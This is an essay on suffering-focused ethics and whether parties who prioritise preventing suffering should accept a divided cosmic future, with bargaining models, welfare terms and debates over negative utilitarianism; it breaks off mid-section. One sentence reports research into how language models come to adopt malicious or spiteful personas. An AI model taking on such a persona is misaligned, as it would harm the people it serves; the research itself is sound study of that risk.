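# Suffering-focused values and the division of the cosmic future

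## Suffering-focused values and proposals to divide the future

Several philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future have proposed that groups with different values divide the universe among themselves. In the simplest version, one party gets a tenth of the galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach, other parties get the rest, and each does as it likes with its share. A value system's region is the part of the reachable universe it receives. A bare split is a deal that sets the borders between regions but puts no conditions on what owners do within them.

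Most parties could judge a proposal to divide the future by what they would build with their own share. A party whose main aim is to prevent suffering also has to consider what the others would build with theirs, because suffering there matters to it just as much. The proposals mostly leave open whether such a party has reason to accept a divided future, and on what conditions.

### The proposals so far

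Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, trace the idea of dividing the future to books of the 1990s such as Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which biological and enhanced humans keep Earth while computerised minds live on hardware across the Solar System. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered turning almost the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", an arrangement of matter that yields as much pleasure as possible, and keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. Baum and Owe favour a general form of this plan, which would preserve Earth and its surroundings and optimise everything else for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary runs, what happens inside it, and which conception of value governs the rest. The last question matters far more than the other two to someone worried about suffering.

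Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a similar example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. Most people in the example hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians build their own utopia across every other accessible galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the groups might reach this arrangement by trade even if one were much smaller than the other. They see trade and compromise as the most likely route to a mostly great future, but only under the right conditions.

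*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, gives the most detailed picture. It describes a possible future divided into shells around Earth. People in the innermost shell live much as people do now, with cars and ordinary jobs, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. The shells beyond it offer, in order, lives that last for centuries, material abundance, and simulated worlds. The outermost shells hold whatever arrangement of matter best serves some very demanding ideal, perhaps vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria, or perhaps something with no minds at all.

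The author puts the chance of this outcome at about 5 percent and builds the figure from four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| People with "mundane" values and people with "exotic" ones have comparable influence when the allocation happens | 50% |
| The two groups still want different resources at that point | 45% |
| The allocation lasts | 30% |

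Multiplying the probabilities together, which the author calls naive, gives 5 percent. Persistence has the lowest probability because values may drift over cosmic time, and nobody may be able to hold distant descendants to an old contract. The estimate covers only this one arrangement. A future in which a dozen parties all want distant galaxies and share them out would also count as a division, but the 5 percent doesn't indicate how likely that is.

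Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that such a deal is easiest to strike before anyone launches the first von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from local materials as they spread. Afterwards, negotiation becomes very slow. If representatives from galaxies across the Virgo Supercluster met at its centre, one round of talks would take about 110 million years. Tomasik describes two forms an early deal could take. The factions could each expand into a different portion of the universe, or they could agree on a single compromise payload for the probes to spread evenly everywhere. The shared payload removes any motive to colonise more than one's share, and it gives every faction some influence over what happens in every galaxy.

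An early deal to divide the future could be made hastily. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on a partition of the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. The future could also be divided without any bargain over values. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post of July 2026, criticises a published scenario in which the distribution of wealth before artificial general intelligence becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up other people's galaxies.

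### Why division appeals

Dividing the future is attractive because people who want different things can each get nearly all of what they want. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes two clusters of values. Mundane values, such as raising children, being admired by friends or praying at a particular holy site, need modest resources close to Earth, and more galaxies would add little to them. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are better fulfilled with every extra galaxy and give no special weight to the near future or to Earth.

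In a small model from the essay, the exotic side receives a share *x* of nearby resources and a share *y* of distant resources, and the mundane side receives the rest. Mundane utility is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and exotic utility is *x* + 100*y*, so each side values its preferred kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other kind. If the two sides split both kinds equally, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. Two standard bargaining rules, one that maximises the product of the parties' gains and one that equalises their proportional gains, both select this second outcome.

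The size of the universe makes dividing it easier. Baum and Owe cite estimates of 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> stars in the Milky Way and a similar number of galaxies in the universe, so the side that wants to optimise the cosmos could give up an entire galaxy and lose only a tiny fraction of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that differences in patience or attitude to risk also create room for trade. For example, one group may want goods soon, while another is happy to wait for a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

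The gains shrink when two parties both want as much as they can get of the same kind of resource. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, even though her values seem closer to Bob's. Two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their own favourite kind of mind are in the same position as Annie and Bob, so a border between them lets each keep its share but does little more for them.

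### Values that cover every region

In all of these examples, another party's region is at worst a missed opportunity. A total utilitarian who gives up the Milky Way loses whatever bliss it might have held, but still counts a pleasant human civilisation there as good. Total utilitarians have universe-wide values, meaning values that depend on what happens in every region, whoever owns it. They need not worry much about the region they give up, because it is small and what happens there is, in their view, positive.

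Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering also cares about what happens throughout the universe, but may see what a neighbour builds as a harm that owning more territory would not undo. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people each own a distant galaxy and choose between simulating themselves and creating something that everyone values. The model assumes that each owner places negligible value on the others' self-simulations. A suffering-focused owner could not accept that assumption, because some of the simulated people might be miserable.

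A reader of *Stratified Utopia* raised this problem in the comments. The reader wrote that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative" and that no division of nature will please both someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering and someone who sees a fully managed environment as a kind of torture. The essay's author replied that such clashes are rare among the values people actually hold. The author argued that negative utilitarians like Tomasik care about scale and the far future, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth's wildlife does.

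That is true, but it does not answer the objection. People can care about what happens in distant galaxies without wanting to own them, and the suffering-focused party would own only some. Another commenter observed that the distant shell would end up divided among many contending groups with long-term aims. The suffering-focused party would have to worry about those groups, since they would hold most of the resources. The author conceded one hard case, a person satisfied only if no suffering exists on Earth, and had no good answer except that such people seem rare. Some people do mind suffering anywhere, and for them the same difficulty arises on a larger scale.

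Tomasik's position shows what people with suffering-focused values might ask for. He has serious reservations about space colonisation, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against future suffering. Welfare terms are conditions like these, which limit suffering in regions that others own. At least one proposal already includes them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every craft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI guard to enforce property rights and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.

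### The suffering-focused family

A suffering-focused view is any moral view that gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, credits the term to Tomasik and uses it for a range of positions that differ considerably in theory. The best known is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that minimises suffering. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes four versions of it by strength. These versions have different implications for a neighbour's plan to fill an empty galaxy with blissful lives.

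Under absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering matters. The neighbour's project therefore adds nothing of value, even if no one in that galaxy ever suffers. On this view, it would also be no loss if the inhabitants later traded their bliss for a painless life of muzak and potatoes, to use Ord's example.

On the lexical version, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Someone who holds this view welcomes the galaxy if it is free of pain but objects to it if even one inhabitant pricks a thumb.

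The lexical-threshold version lets happiness outweigh the thorn but holds that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) defines the view in terms of a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one makes a population worse, no matter how many excellent lives come with it. On this view, the neighbour may have thorns but not even one tortured inhabitant. "Lexical view" covers both this position and the stricter one before it.

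Weak negative utilitarianism weighs suffering against happiness at a set ratio. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a galaxy with 10 units of happiness and 5 of suffering is bad on balance (10 against 50), and one with 100 units of happiness and the same suffering is good.

Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, uses the wider category of "downside-focused" views, which in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely before making good ones more likely. The category includes people who accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. It can also include a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, if she believes that preventing vast misery is easier than creating vast bliss. It excludes a weak negative utilitarian who has a mild exchange rate and is optimistic about the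 future.

### Why people hold these views, and why others reject them

Much of the support for suffering-focused values comes from thinking directly about extreme suffering. Vinding notes that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant a stranger would be tortured for an hour, and he asks why it should matter who the victim is or how far away. He then applies this reasoning to a cosmic population of 10<sup>32</sup> people. If 99.999999 percent of them live extremely happy lives and the rest live in extreme suffering, 10<sup>24</sup> people are suffering, far more than Earth could ever hold, and the happiness of the majority does nothing for them. The Asymmetry is also intuitively appealing. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the intuition by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

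Mogensen offers an argument that relies less on horror. Many people would agree that adding excellent lives to any population, however many, makes things worse overall if enough lives slightly below the level worth living are added with them. Many would also agree that some number of lives of unbroken agony is worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. Suppose also that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking. It follows that even one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Replacing the slightly bad lives in the original addition with one life of agony therefore makes the result worse still, so no number of excellent lives can compensate for that life. This is the lexical-threshold view. Mogensen does not endorse it, but examines what one has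 to give up to avoid it. One candidate is the premise about slightly bad lives, since perhaps some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives only just not worth living.

Critics mainly object that these views give too little weight to the good things in life, and so favour outcomes that the people affected would reject. Ord points out that people constantly accept some suffering for something better, as when they train at the gym or sit hungry through the end of a good film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness. At the ten-to-one rate the trade is wrong, though it benefits each person and harms nobody. Ord also argues that the threshold version conflicts with continuity. If agony can be reduced to a pinprick through barely noticeable steps, and each step is only finitely worse than the next, then agony is only finitely worse than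 a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. A defender of the threshold must therefore accept that badness jumps suddenly somewhere between the two. Critics add that anyone who aims strictly to minimise suffering seems bound to welcome the end of all life.

These objections remain in dispute. Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord for making strong claims without caveats and without citing published work that challenges them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* also replies to him. Ord allows that someone could accept the sudden jump if pressed. His gym and cinema cases also differ from the ones that matter most for a divided universe. In his cases, the person who suffers also benefits and has chosen the exchange. In Vinding's cosmic population, the suffering and the happiness fall to different people, and a reader can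 accept everything Ord says about the gym and still object to that.

### S-risks and the organisations that work on them

Suffering-focused people most want to rule out s-risks (short for suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* focuses on intense, involuntary suffering among large numbers of future beings and sorts the possible causes into three types. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other goal, as when a civilisation runs huge computations on minds that suffer. Agential s-risks come from actors who intend harm, such as a vengeful ruler with powerful technology. Natural s-risks arise without anyone causing them, as the suffering of wild animals does now. If an agreement only divided the future into regions, any of the three could occur inside a region without its owner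 breaking a rule.

The guide cites factory farming as a small-scale precedent: farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, while people grew richer. It also concedes that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. People who expect the future to be very good may therefore reasonably put other work first, while those with suffering-focused views have stronger reason to prioritize s-risks.

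Two small organisations do so. One, the Center on Long-Term Risk, concentrates on advanced AI, especially conflict between powerful AI systems. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its director Jesse Clifton stepped down in January 2025, and Tristan Cook now runs it as managing director. One team studies how language models come to adopt malicious personas, including which kinds of training might make a model spiteful. Another works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For 2026, the organisation planned to turn the bargaining work into concrete requests to AI companies and to hire several researchers, and it aimed to raise $400,000.

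The Center for Reducing Suffering works more on ethics and outreach. It says it aims to prevent the worst forms of suffering for all sentient beings, now and in the long-term future, and it gives away its books and essays. For 2026 it planned a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks, more research on suffering-focused ethics and the publication of Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*. Individual donors provide all its funding. The *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

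## What a bare division of territory is worth to them

Suppose someone offers a party of suffering minimisers a region of its own and nothing more. A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the offer is worth. Let all reachable resources add up to 1. The party holds a share *p* and keeps it free of suffering. Each unit of resources elsewhere contains suffering *d* on average, so a bare split leaves total suffering of (1 − *p*)*d*.

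If the party instead fights for everything, it has a probability *p* of winning, which means no suffering, and a probability 1 − *p* of losing, which means the full amount *d*. The expected suffering is again (1 − *p*)*d*, so on this measure the split is worth the same as the fight.

The model sets the party's share equal to its chance of winning because, as Tomasik argues, a faction will refuse any deal that gives it less than it could expect from fighting on. Compromises therefore tend to follow the odds of victory. One can treat a faction with a chance *p* of winning as if it already owned a universe *p* times the size of the real one. In his example, a maximiser of paperclips competes with a maximiser of staples, with odds of two to one. If both care only about the average outcome, and no object serves both aims, neither gains by swapping the contest for a guaranteed split of two-thirds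 and one-third.

A split does avoid the losses of a war, which might itself cause a great deal of suffering. It also removes the gamble of winning or losing everything. That matters to a cautious party, who thinks suffering gets more than proportionally worse as the amount grows, but not to one who simply counts the amount. A party that cares above all about there being no suffering anywhere should prefer to fight, since only total victory could bring that about. Tomasik describes agents of this general type, who value each additional share of control more than the last. For example, someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would rather have a 50 percent chance of all the matter *M*, worth *M*²/2 on average, than a guaranteed half, worth *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

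### What welfare terms would add

Now suppose the other owners agree to welfare terms that cut suffering in their regions by a fraction *c*. If the party keeps its territory, the total falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*d*. If it gives up all its territory in return for the terms, and the new owners observe them there too, the total is (1 − *c*)*d*, which is lower than the bare split's (1 − *p*)*d* whenever *c* is greater than *p*. The density *d* cancels out, so the party can make this comparison without knowing how much suffering to expect.

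Suppose a party has 5 percent of the resources, and the terms it could agree with others would remove 90 percent of the suffering. The amount of suffering if others owned everything and accepted no terms is set at 100.

| Outcome | Suffering left |
| --- | --- |
| Fight for everything | 95 on average |
| Bare split | 95 |
| Welfare terms, party gives up its territory | 10 |
| Welfare terms, party keeps its territory | 9.5 |

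MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, estimates that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 5 percent share is a billion galaxies. Owning these galaxies spares the universe 5 units of suffering under a bare split, but only half a unit once the terms are in force. A 6 percent reduction in suffering everywhere would be worth more to this party than owning its share. For a party with half the universe, the reduction would have to exceed 50 percent to be worth more than its share.

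The party has hardly any use for territory except to keep others from building on it, so territory is worth little to it. Tomasik remarks that negative utilitarians want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but do not need vast amounts, because they are not trying to fill the cosmos with anything. They also need not regret leaving it empty. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding recalls that as a classical utilitarian he thought the absence of sentient life was tragic, and that failing to create a large happy population was in some ways the moral equivalent of genocide. He now thinks that death is bad because it involves suffering and frustrated preferences, which someone who never exists does not have.

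The size of the universe also affects the suffering minimiser differently from most other parties. If astronomers found twice as many reachable galaxies and each party kept the same share, a group that fills galaxies with bliss could create twice as much of it. The suffering minimiser would own twice as much empty space, but there would be twice as much suffering outside its territory.

In an example from Tomasik, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats have to go. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning total control, which it values at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists took half the habitats, half the suffering would remain, so they would again get 50. They could instead remove 60 percent of the suffering animals across the whole territory, starting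 with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. Some copies of everything would survive, along with robots and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory, so both sides would get 60 for certain.

This works because the two sides want different things from the same territory. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might create a society of blissful, wise beings. A neighbour's utopia without the suffering would be a similar hybrid, if the neighbour doesn't need the suffering for anything.

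The model simplifies by adding up suffering region by region, which is right for a party that counts amounts but not for every view. It also uses one average density of suffering, though some owners would be much crueller than others. If the party's 5 percent would otherwise have gone to the cruellest owners, holding it might prevent 20 percent of all suffering, and the terms would then have to prevent more than 20 percent to be the better choice.

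### How the answer depends on the view

For an absolute negative utilitarian, the figures need no adjustment. On a lexical-threshold view, *d* is the density of suffering beyond the threshold, and *c* is the reduction in that density. Terms that removed 90 percent of everyday pain but did not reduce torture would have a *c* of zero. A party that gave up its galaxies in exchange for such terms would be worse off, because torture would be possible in 100 percent of the universe instead of 95 percent. But a ban only on torture, if it worked, would achieve almost everything the party wanted, even if it did nothing to reduce ordinary aches and disappointments.

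The threshold is hard to place. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding calls suffering "black" if the person enduring it judges, even for a moment, that nothing could outweigh it, and "red" if it is intense but the person does not judge it that way. He gives priority to preventing black suffering and accepts that in theory a split second of it is worse than any duration of red suffering. In practice, outsiders can rarely tell which kind someone is experiencing, and red suffering that goes on long enough will probably turn black, so he advises staying well away from both. Welfare terms written for a party with these values would need to set limits far below the point where suffering becomes unbearable.

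A weak negative utilitarian has more reason to keep territory, because it also values the happy lives there. Suppose the party's own region would produce *h* units of happiness per unit of resources, and suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness. If the party gives up all its territory for welfare terms, it now loses *ph* units of happiness. The exchange is still worthwhile if *w*(*c* − *p*)*d* is greater than *ph*, which means *c* must be greater than *p*(1 + *h*/(*wd*)).

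With a 5 percent share and suffering weighted ten to one against happiness, the required reduction would rise from 5 percent to 15 if the territory produced 20 times as much happiness per unit of resources as the others produce suffering. At 100 times, it would be 55 percent. Beyond 170 times, even a 90 percent reduction would not compensate for the loss of the territory. With a weight of four to one, that limit falls to 68 times. MacAskill reports a personal estimate, from draft work on moral uncertainty, that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, so neither weight is extreme.

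A party that holds a weak view and expects its neighbours to be fairly humane should therefore want territory as well as terms. It loses less by ceding territory if the neighbours would also fill it with happy lives, because it then loses only the difference between the happy lives they would create and those it would have created.

### Whether one bad region can spoil a good future

Suppose a divided future goes wonderfully in every region except one, whose owner runs a small hell. Many people would still call the future as a whole good. A related case has long served as an objection to negative utilitarianism. It compares a "near-perfect paradise", a huge population of extremely happy lives that each contain something slightly bad, with a much smaller population of purely hellish lives. If the paradise is large enough, its slight bads add up to more than all the bad in the hell. A view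 on which we should simply minimise the total bad therefore implies that the hell is better, and critics take this as a reason to reject it.

Vinding replies, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, that the view has this implication only if mild suffering can always add up to something worse than extreme suffering. That is false on lexical versions of the view, and Vinding takes the objection as a good reason to hold one.

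He also thinks the usual wording makes the paradise sound better than it is. A blissful person may feel a pinprick and remain blissful, and someone who drops from 100 units of pleasure to 90 is not suffering. The objection requires a moment in which the person's experience is negative overall, as in a life that runs +100, +100, −1, +100. If each moment of consciousness counts as a separate subject, as some philosophers hold, the paradise contains a vast number of subjects who suffer mildly.

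Finally, Vinding reverses the case with a vast population whose members live at the maximum of 100 units of pleasure, except for one brief moment each at 99. A classical utilitarian must approve of adding a population of maximally hellish lives if this somehow raises those moments to 100 and the blissful population is large enough. The hell in the original case at least replaces some misery, while here it only increases the pleasure of people who had nothing to complain of. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, which answers a philosopher's critique of negative utilitarianism, makes the same comparison and cites surveys in which people tend to give suffering more weight than happiness, especially when they judge imaginary worlds.

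The reversed case is effective against classical utilitarians, but it does not show that a suffering-focused view is right, because someone could reject both conclusions and look for a view that avoids them. The lexical reply also affects what a party would ask for first in a divided universe. Suppose that 19 billion galaxies contain one unit of mild discomfort each, and a single galaxy contains 10 billion units of agony. A party that simply adds these up would first ask for terms about the discomfort, while a lexical party would first ask for terms about the agony.

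A common objection to lexical views is that they rest on a failure of imagination. As Vinding (2022) describes it in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, nobody can picture a vast amount of mild discomfort, so intuitions about how bad it is may be unreliable. But people also have trouble picturing agony, and Vinding argues elsewhere that they avoid thinking about it because the thought is so unpleasant. These two failures bias the comparison between mild discomfort and agony in opposite directions.

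On both the strict and threshold versions, one region of torture makes the whole future worse than an empty universe. But a party considering an offer will seldom be able to choose an empty universe. If the alternative is a future with a thousand such regions, it should welcome a future with one, though it would still prefer none.

Vinding discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's Omelas, a city where everyone else can flourish only as long as one child is kept in filth and misery in a basement. But in a divided future, the happy regions would not normally depend on the hell. The good done elsewhere would then not excuse it, because its owner could close it down without reducing anyone else's happiness.

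People with no special concern for suffering can also hold views on which a tiny region determines whether the future is mostly great. *Better Futures* considers views on which there is a limit to how good a future can be, and a flourishing society around one star gets at least halfway to that limit. If such a view totals goods and bads separately and treats them symmetrically, one star system's worth of bads takes the future more than halfway to the limit on how bad things can be. That is enough to stop a civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> stars from being mostly great, however well the rest goes. If the worst futures are much worse than the best are good, an even smaller amount of bads is enough.

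### When one party's ideal is another's nightmare

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* called some utopias "mutually net negative", and the author replied that people like Tomasik, who object to wild nature, care most about distant galaxies. The commenter was not persuaded, pointing out that other people believe nature has value in itself, so somebody loses out in any given future. The commenter also expected moral intuitions to diverge much further once people could fully act on them. The author granted that this was an empirical question, and suggested that disputes over sacred sites are a more common problem. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque had to make way for it.

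The author's reply is a good point about Earth. If suffering were spread evenly across 20 billion galaxies, the whole Milky Way would contain one twenty-billionth of it. A suffering minimiser could leave Earth's wildlife to the nature lovers in exchange for almost any improvement farther out.

Comparing which resources people want fails to justify dividing up the distant galaxies, because the suffering minimiser objects to how others use theirs. A bare split would permit the "stratified dystopia" imagined in the essay's appendix, which has the same shells around Earth but with simulated hells in some of them and matter optimised for suffering in the outermost.

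Still, the clash is usually less symmetrical than "mutually" suggests. The suffering minimiser sees the neighbour's region as harmful, while the neighbour sees the minimiser's empty galaxies only as a waste. They can trade because the minimiser mainly wants conditions on how the neighbour uses its region, while the neighbour mainly wants territory. In the commenter's example, however, each side sees torture in the other's ideal and would ask the other to give up what it values most. Neither the commenter nor the author offered data on how common such cases are, so any estimate is a guess.

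### The charge of meddling

An owner might reply that what happens in one region is no business of the people in another. The economist Amartya Sen starts from the same thought in his 1970 paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. If you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most people would like to see your walls white. You should also be free to choose whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

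Sen showed that even a very modest rule of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle. This principle, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) describes as a standard assumption in economics, holds that if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare is higher in the preferred one. In Sen's example, two people, Lewd and Prude, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

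If each man controls his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", because Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. Likewise, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", because Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it himself. "Lewd reads" therefore ranks above "Prude reads", although both men prefer the opposite. If people can have any preferences at all, no rule for combining them can always respect both unanimous preferences and a private sphere for at least two people.

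A bare split can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one owner saves a little money by using software that suffers, while a neighbouring suffering minimiser owns a billion galaxies it barely needs. If each simply controls its own region, the software keeps suffering and the galaxies stay empty. Both might prefer that the first owner switch to painless software in exchange for some of the galaxies.

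The economist Julian Blau later proved that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about one another's private choices. Sen suggested that liberty may depend on people learning to respect those choices, which would mean that the suffering minimiser should stop minding what others do in their own regions. But several critics, including the philosopher Allan Gibbard, replied that Sen's account of rights leaves out the freedom to give them up by contract. Lewd and Prude could make such a contract, and so could the owners of two regions. An owner who accepts welfare terms in return for compensation is exercising a right, and it is hard to call the offer meddling if the owner was free to refuse it.

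It has more force if the party wants a say in the rules of division, before anyone owns anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some preferences should not count at that stage. According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* entry, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external ones, about what other people do or get. Your wish to be rich and mine should both go into the calculation, but my wish that you be poor should not, because it would let me count twice when everyone is supposed to count for one. A wish about how strangers run their own galaxies looks clearly external.

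The suffering-focused party can reply that it speaks for the victims. An owner's choice of wall colour affects the owner, but creating and tormenting a mind harms someone else, who never agreed to the arrangement. In Dworkin's terms, that mind's wish for the agony to stop is clearly a personal preference. If the negotiators left it out, they did not count everyone for one. The party's demand restores the missing preference, so it does not count anything twice. The double-counting objection would apply again if the victims already had effective representatives.

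This reply justifies less than some suffering-focused views call for. It gives the party no claim against a neighbour who runs painful ultramarathons or chooses a hard life for the sake of art, although an absolute negative utilitarian also regrets that suffering. It also needs a test for who counts as a victim, because others can claim to speak for victims too. The person who regards life in a fully managed environment as a kind of torture, for example, could say that its inhabitants need rescuing.

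Vinding judges an experience by the verdict of those who undergo it, so contented inhabitants of a managed world would not count as victims, whatever outsiders felt on their behalf. His example of someone who does count is Dax Cowart, who lost his father and two-thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for ten months. He went on to earn a law degree, marry and live what he considered a happy life, and he still maintained that the doctors should have let him die. Vinding refuses to tell people like Cowart that they are wrong. Because the same person may judge differently on a good day, this principle favours one verdict over another, and Vinding says openly that he sides with whoever is worst off. For animals and other beings that cannot give a verdict, he goes by intensity, giving the same priority to suffering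 as intense as the kind people call unbearable.

### Suffering that nobody observes

Prude objected because the thought of Lewd enjoying the book made him uncomfortable, and he would have had no complaint if he hadn't known about it. Some versions of a divided future would keep people similarly unaware of what others do. *Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" that stop information from the outer shells from reaching people nearer Earth. Even without firewalls, distance would hide a great deal, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry most galaxies out of contact with one another.

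None of this makes the suffering matter less on a suffering-focused view, because agony is bad because of how it feels to the one in agony, and it feels the same when no one else is left to observe it. Vinding gives priority to preventing extreme suffering wherever in space and time it might occur, and he quotes the philosopher David Pearce on how easily people persuade themselves that distant events are "somehow less real than this here-and-now". A bargain in which some unknown being suffers terribly may not sound too bad, so Vinding suggests imagining that the being is the person you love most. If the bargain then seems unacceptable, you tolerated it earlier because you didn't know the victim.

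Someone who only dislikes hearing about a neighbour's hells should therefore gladly accept a firewall that keeps them ignorant, and might even give something up to get one. A suffering minimiser would gain nothing from the firewall, and it may do harm by hiding whether the neighbour was keeping to the terms. In the model, *c* stands for the suffering that the terms actually remove. If owners promised a 90 percent reduction but half of them, holding half the resources, secretly ignored the promise, the actual reduction would be 45 percent. For a party with a 5 percent share, that would still be far better than the bare split, but 55 units of suffering would remain instead of the 10 it had been told to expect.

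## What would happen without an agreement

When parties fail to agree, each gets its no-deal outcome, which is what it can expect from carrying on alone. For a suffering minimiser, that is (1 − *p*)*d* in the model above. Estimating this requires *p*, the share of resources that suffering-focused people could win by themselves, and *d*, the density of suffering in other owners' regions if nobody asked them to prevent it.

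Concern about suffering affects both *d* and *p*. Someone who owns a galaxy and mildly dislikes suffering will probably run it more humanely than someone who doesn't care, which lowers *d*, but only people who give suffering priority count towards *p*.

### How much suffering others would cause

Gloor has offered one of the few numerical estimates of how well a colonised universe would turn out. He judged a near-paradise, with close to the maximum happiness and perhaps a little suffering, to be about 40 times less likely than all colonised futures with much less happiness combined. This gives the near-paradise about a 2.4 percent chance, assuming one of these outcomes occurs. His own reasoning suggested a factor of 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. He thinks there are many more ways to reach a bad future than an excellent one, and that people have a poor record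 of escaping forms of competition that hurt everyone. He would raise the chance of some kind of utopia to perhaps 10 percent if he saw evidence such as many countries banning factory farming within a couple of decades.

This is less bleak than it sounds, because the less happy futures include mediocre ones as well as terrible ones. Gloor thinks that futures in which nearly everyone suffers are also very rare, and that most futures with a lot of suffering would contain happiness too. But a mostly happy future can be very bad by a suffering minimiser's standards. In one of his examples, 99 percent of an astronomically large population is very well off and 1 percent suffers greatly. He counts this as an s-risk, although many people would call it a very good future.

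Tomasik tried to put a lower bound on such estimates in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014). He started from Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>38</sup> humans living in the Virgo Supercluster for 10<sup>10</sup> years, or 10<sup>48</sup> years of experience. He assumed that only 10<sup>−5</sup> of this experience, weighted by intensity, would be negative, which gives 10<sup>43</sup> years of suffering. To match that total, everyone now alive on Earth would have to suffer continuously for about 10<sup>33</sup> years. If 1 percent of the experience were negative, as in Gloor's example, the total would be a thousand times larger.

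Tomasik set his figure lower than he thought likely, and he calls his settings "noisy and arbitrary". He also multiplied the total by 10<sup>−8</sup>, for the chance that colonisation on this scale happens, and by 10<sup>−10</sup>, because it seems incredible that people alive today could influence so vast a future. These discounts leave 10<sup>25</sup> years of suffering. The discounts matter a great deal to someone deciding what to work on now, but much less to parties already negotiating over galaxies, who would know that colonisation was feasible and that their decisions affected it.

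He also assumed that the competitors would be two superpowers with equal odds of controlling the future, one of which would allow an amount of suffering *X* and the other 1.02*X*. Without cooperation the expected amount is 1.01*X*, and he supposed that a compromise would lower this to 1.009*X*, a reduction of about one part in a thousand. If the main contenders are this similar, a deal among them that excludes anyone with strong views about suffering would barely reduce the expected amount.

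### Whether tolerance of suffering spreads faster

Owners might also become less humane as they expand. In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler (2023) argues that a race to colonise space favours people who tolerate suffering. He imagines two groups that both want to fill as many stars as possible with things like pleasure. One has humane values and also wants to avoid suffering, while the other, which he calls the positive utilitarians, has nothing it wants to avoid.

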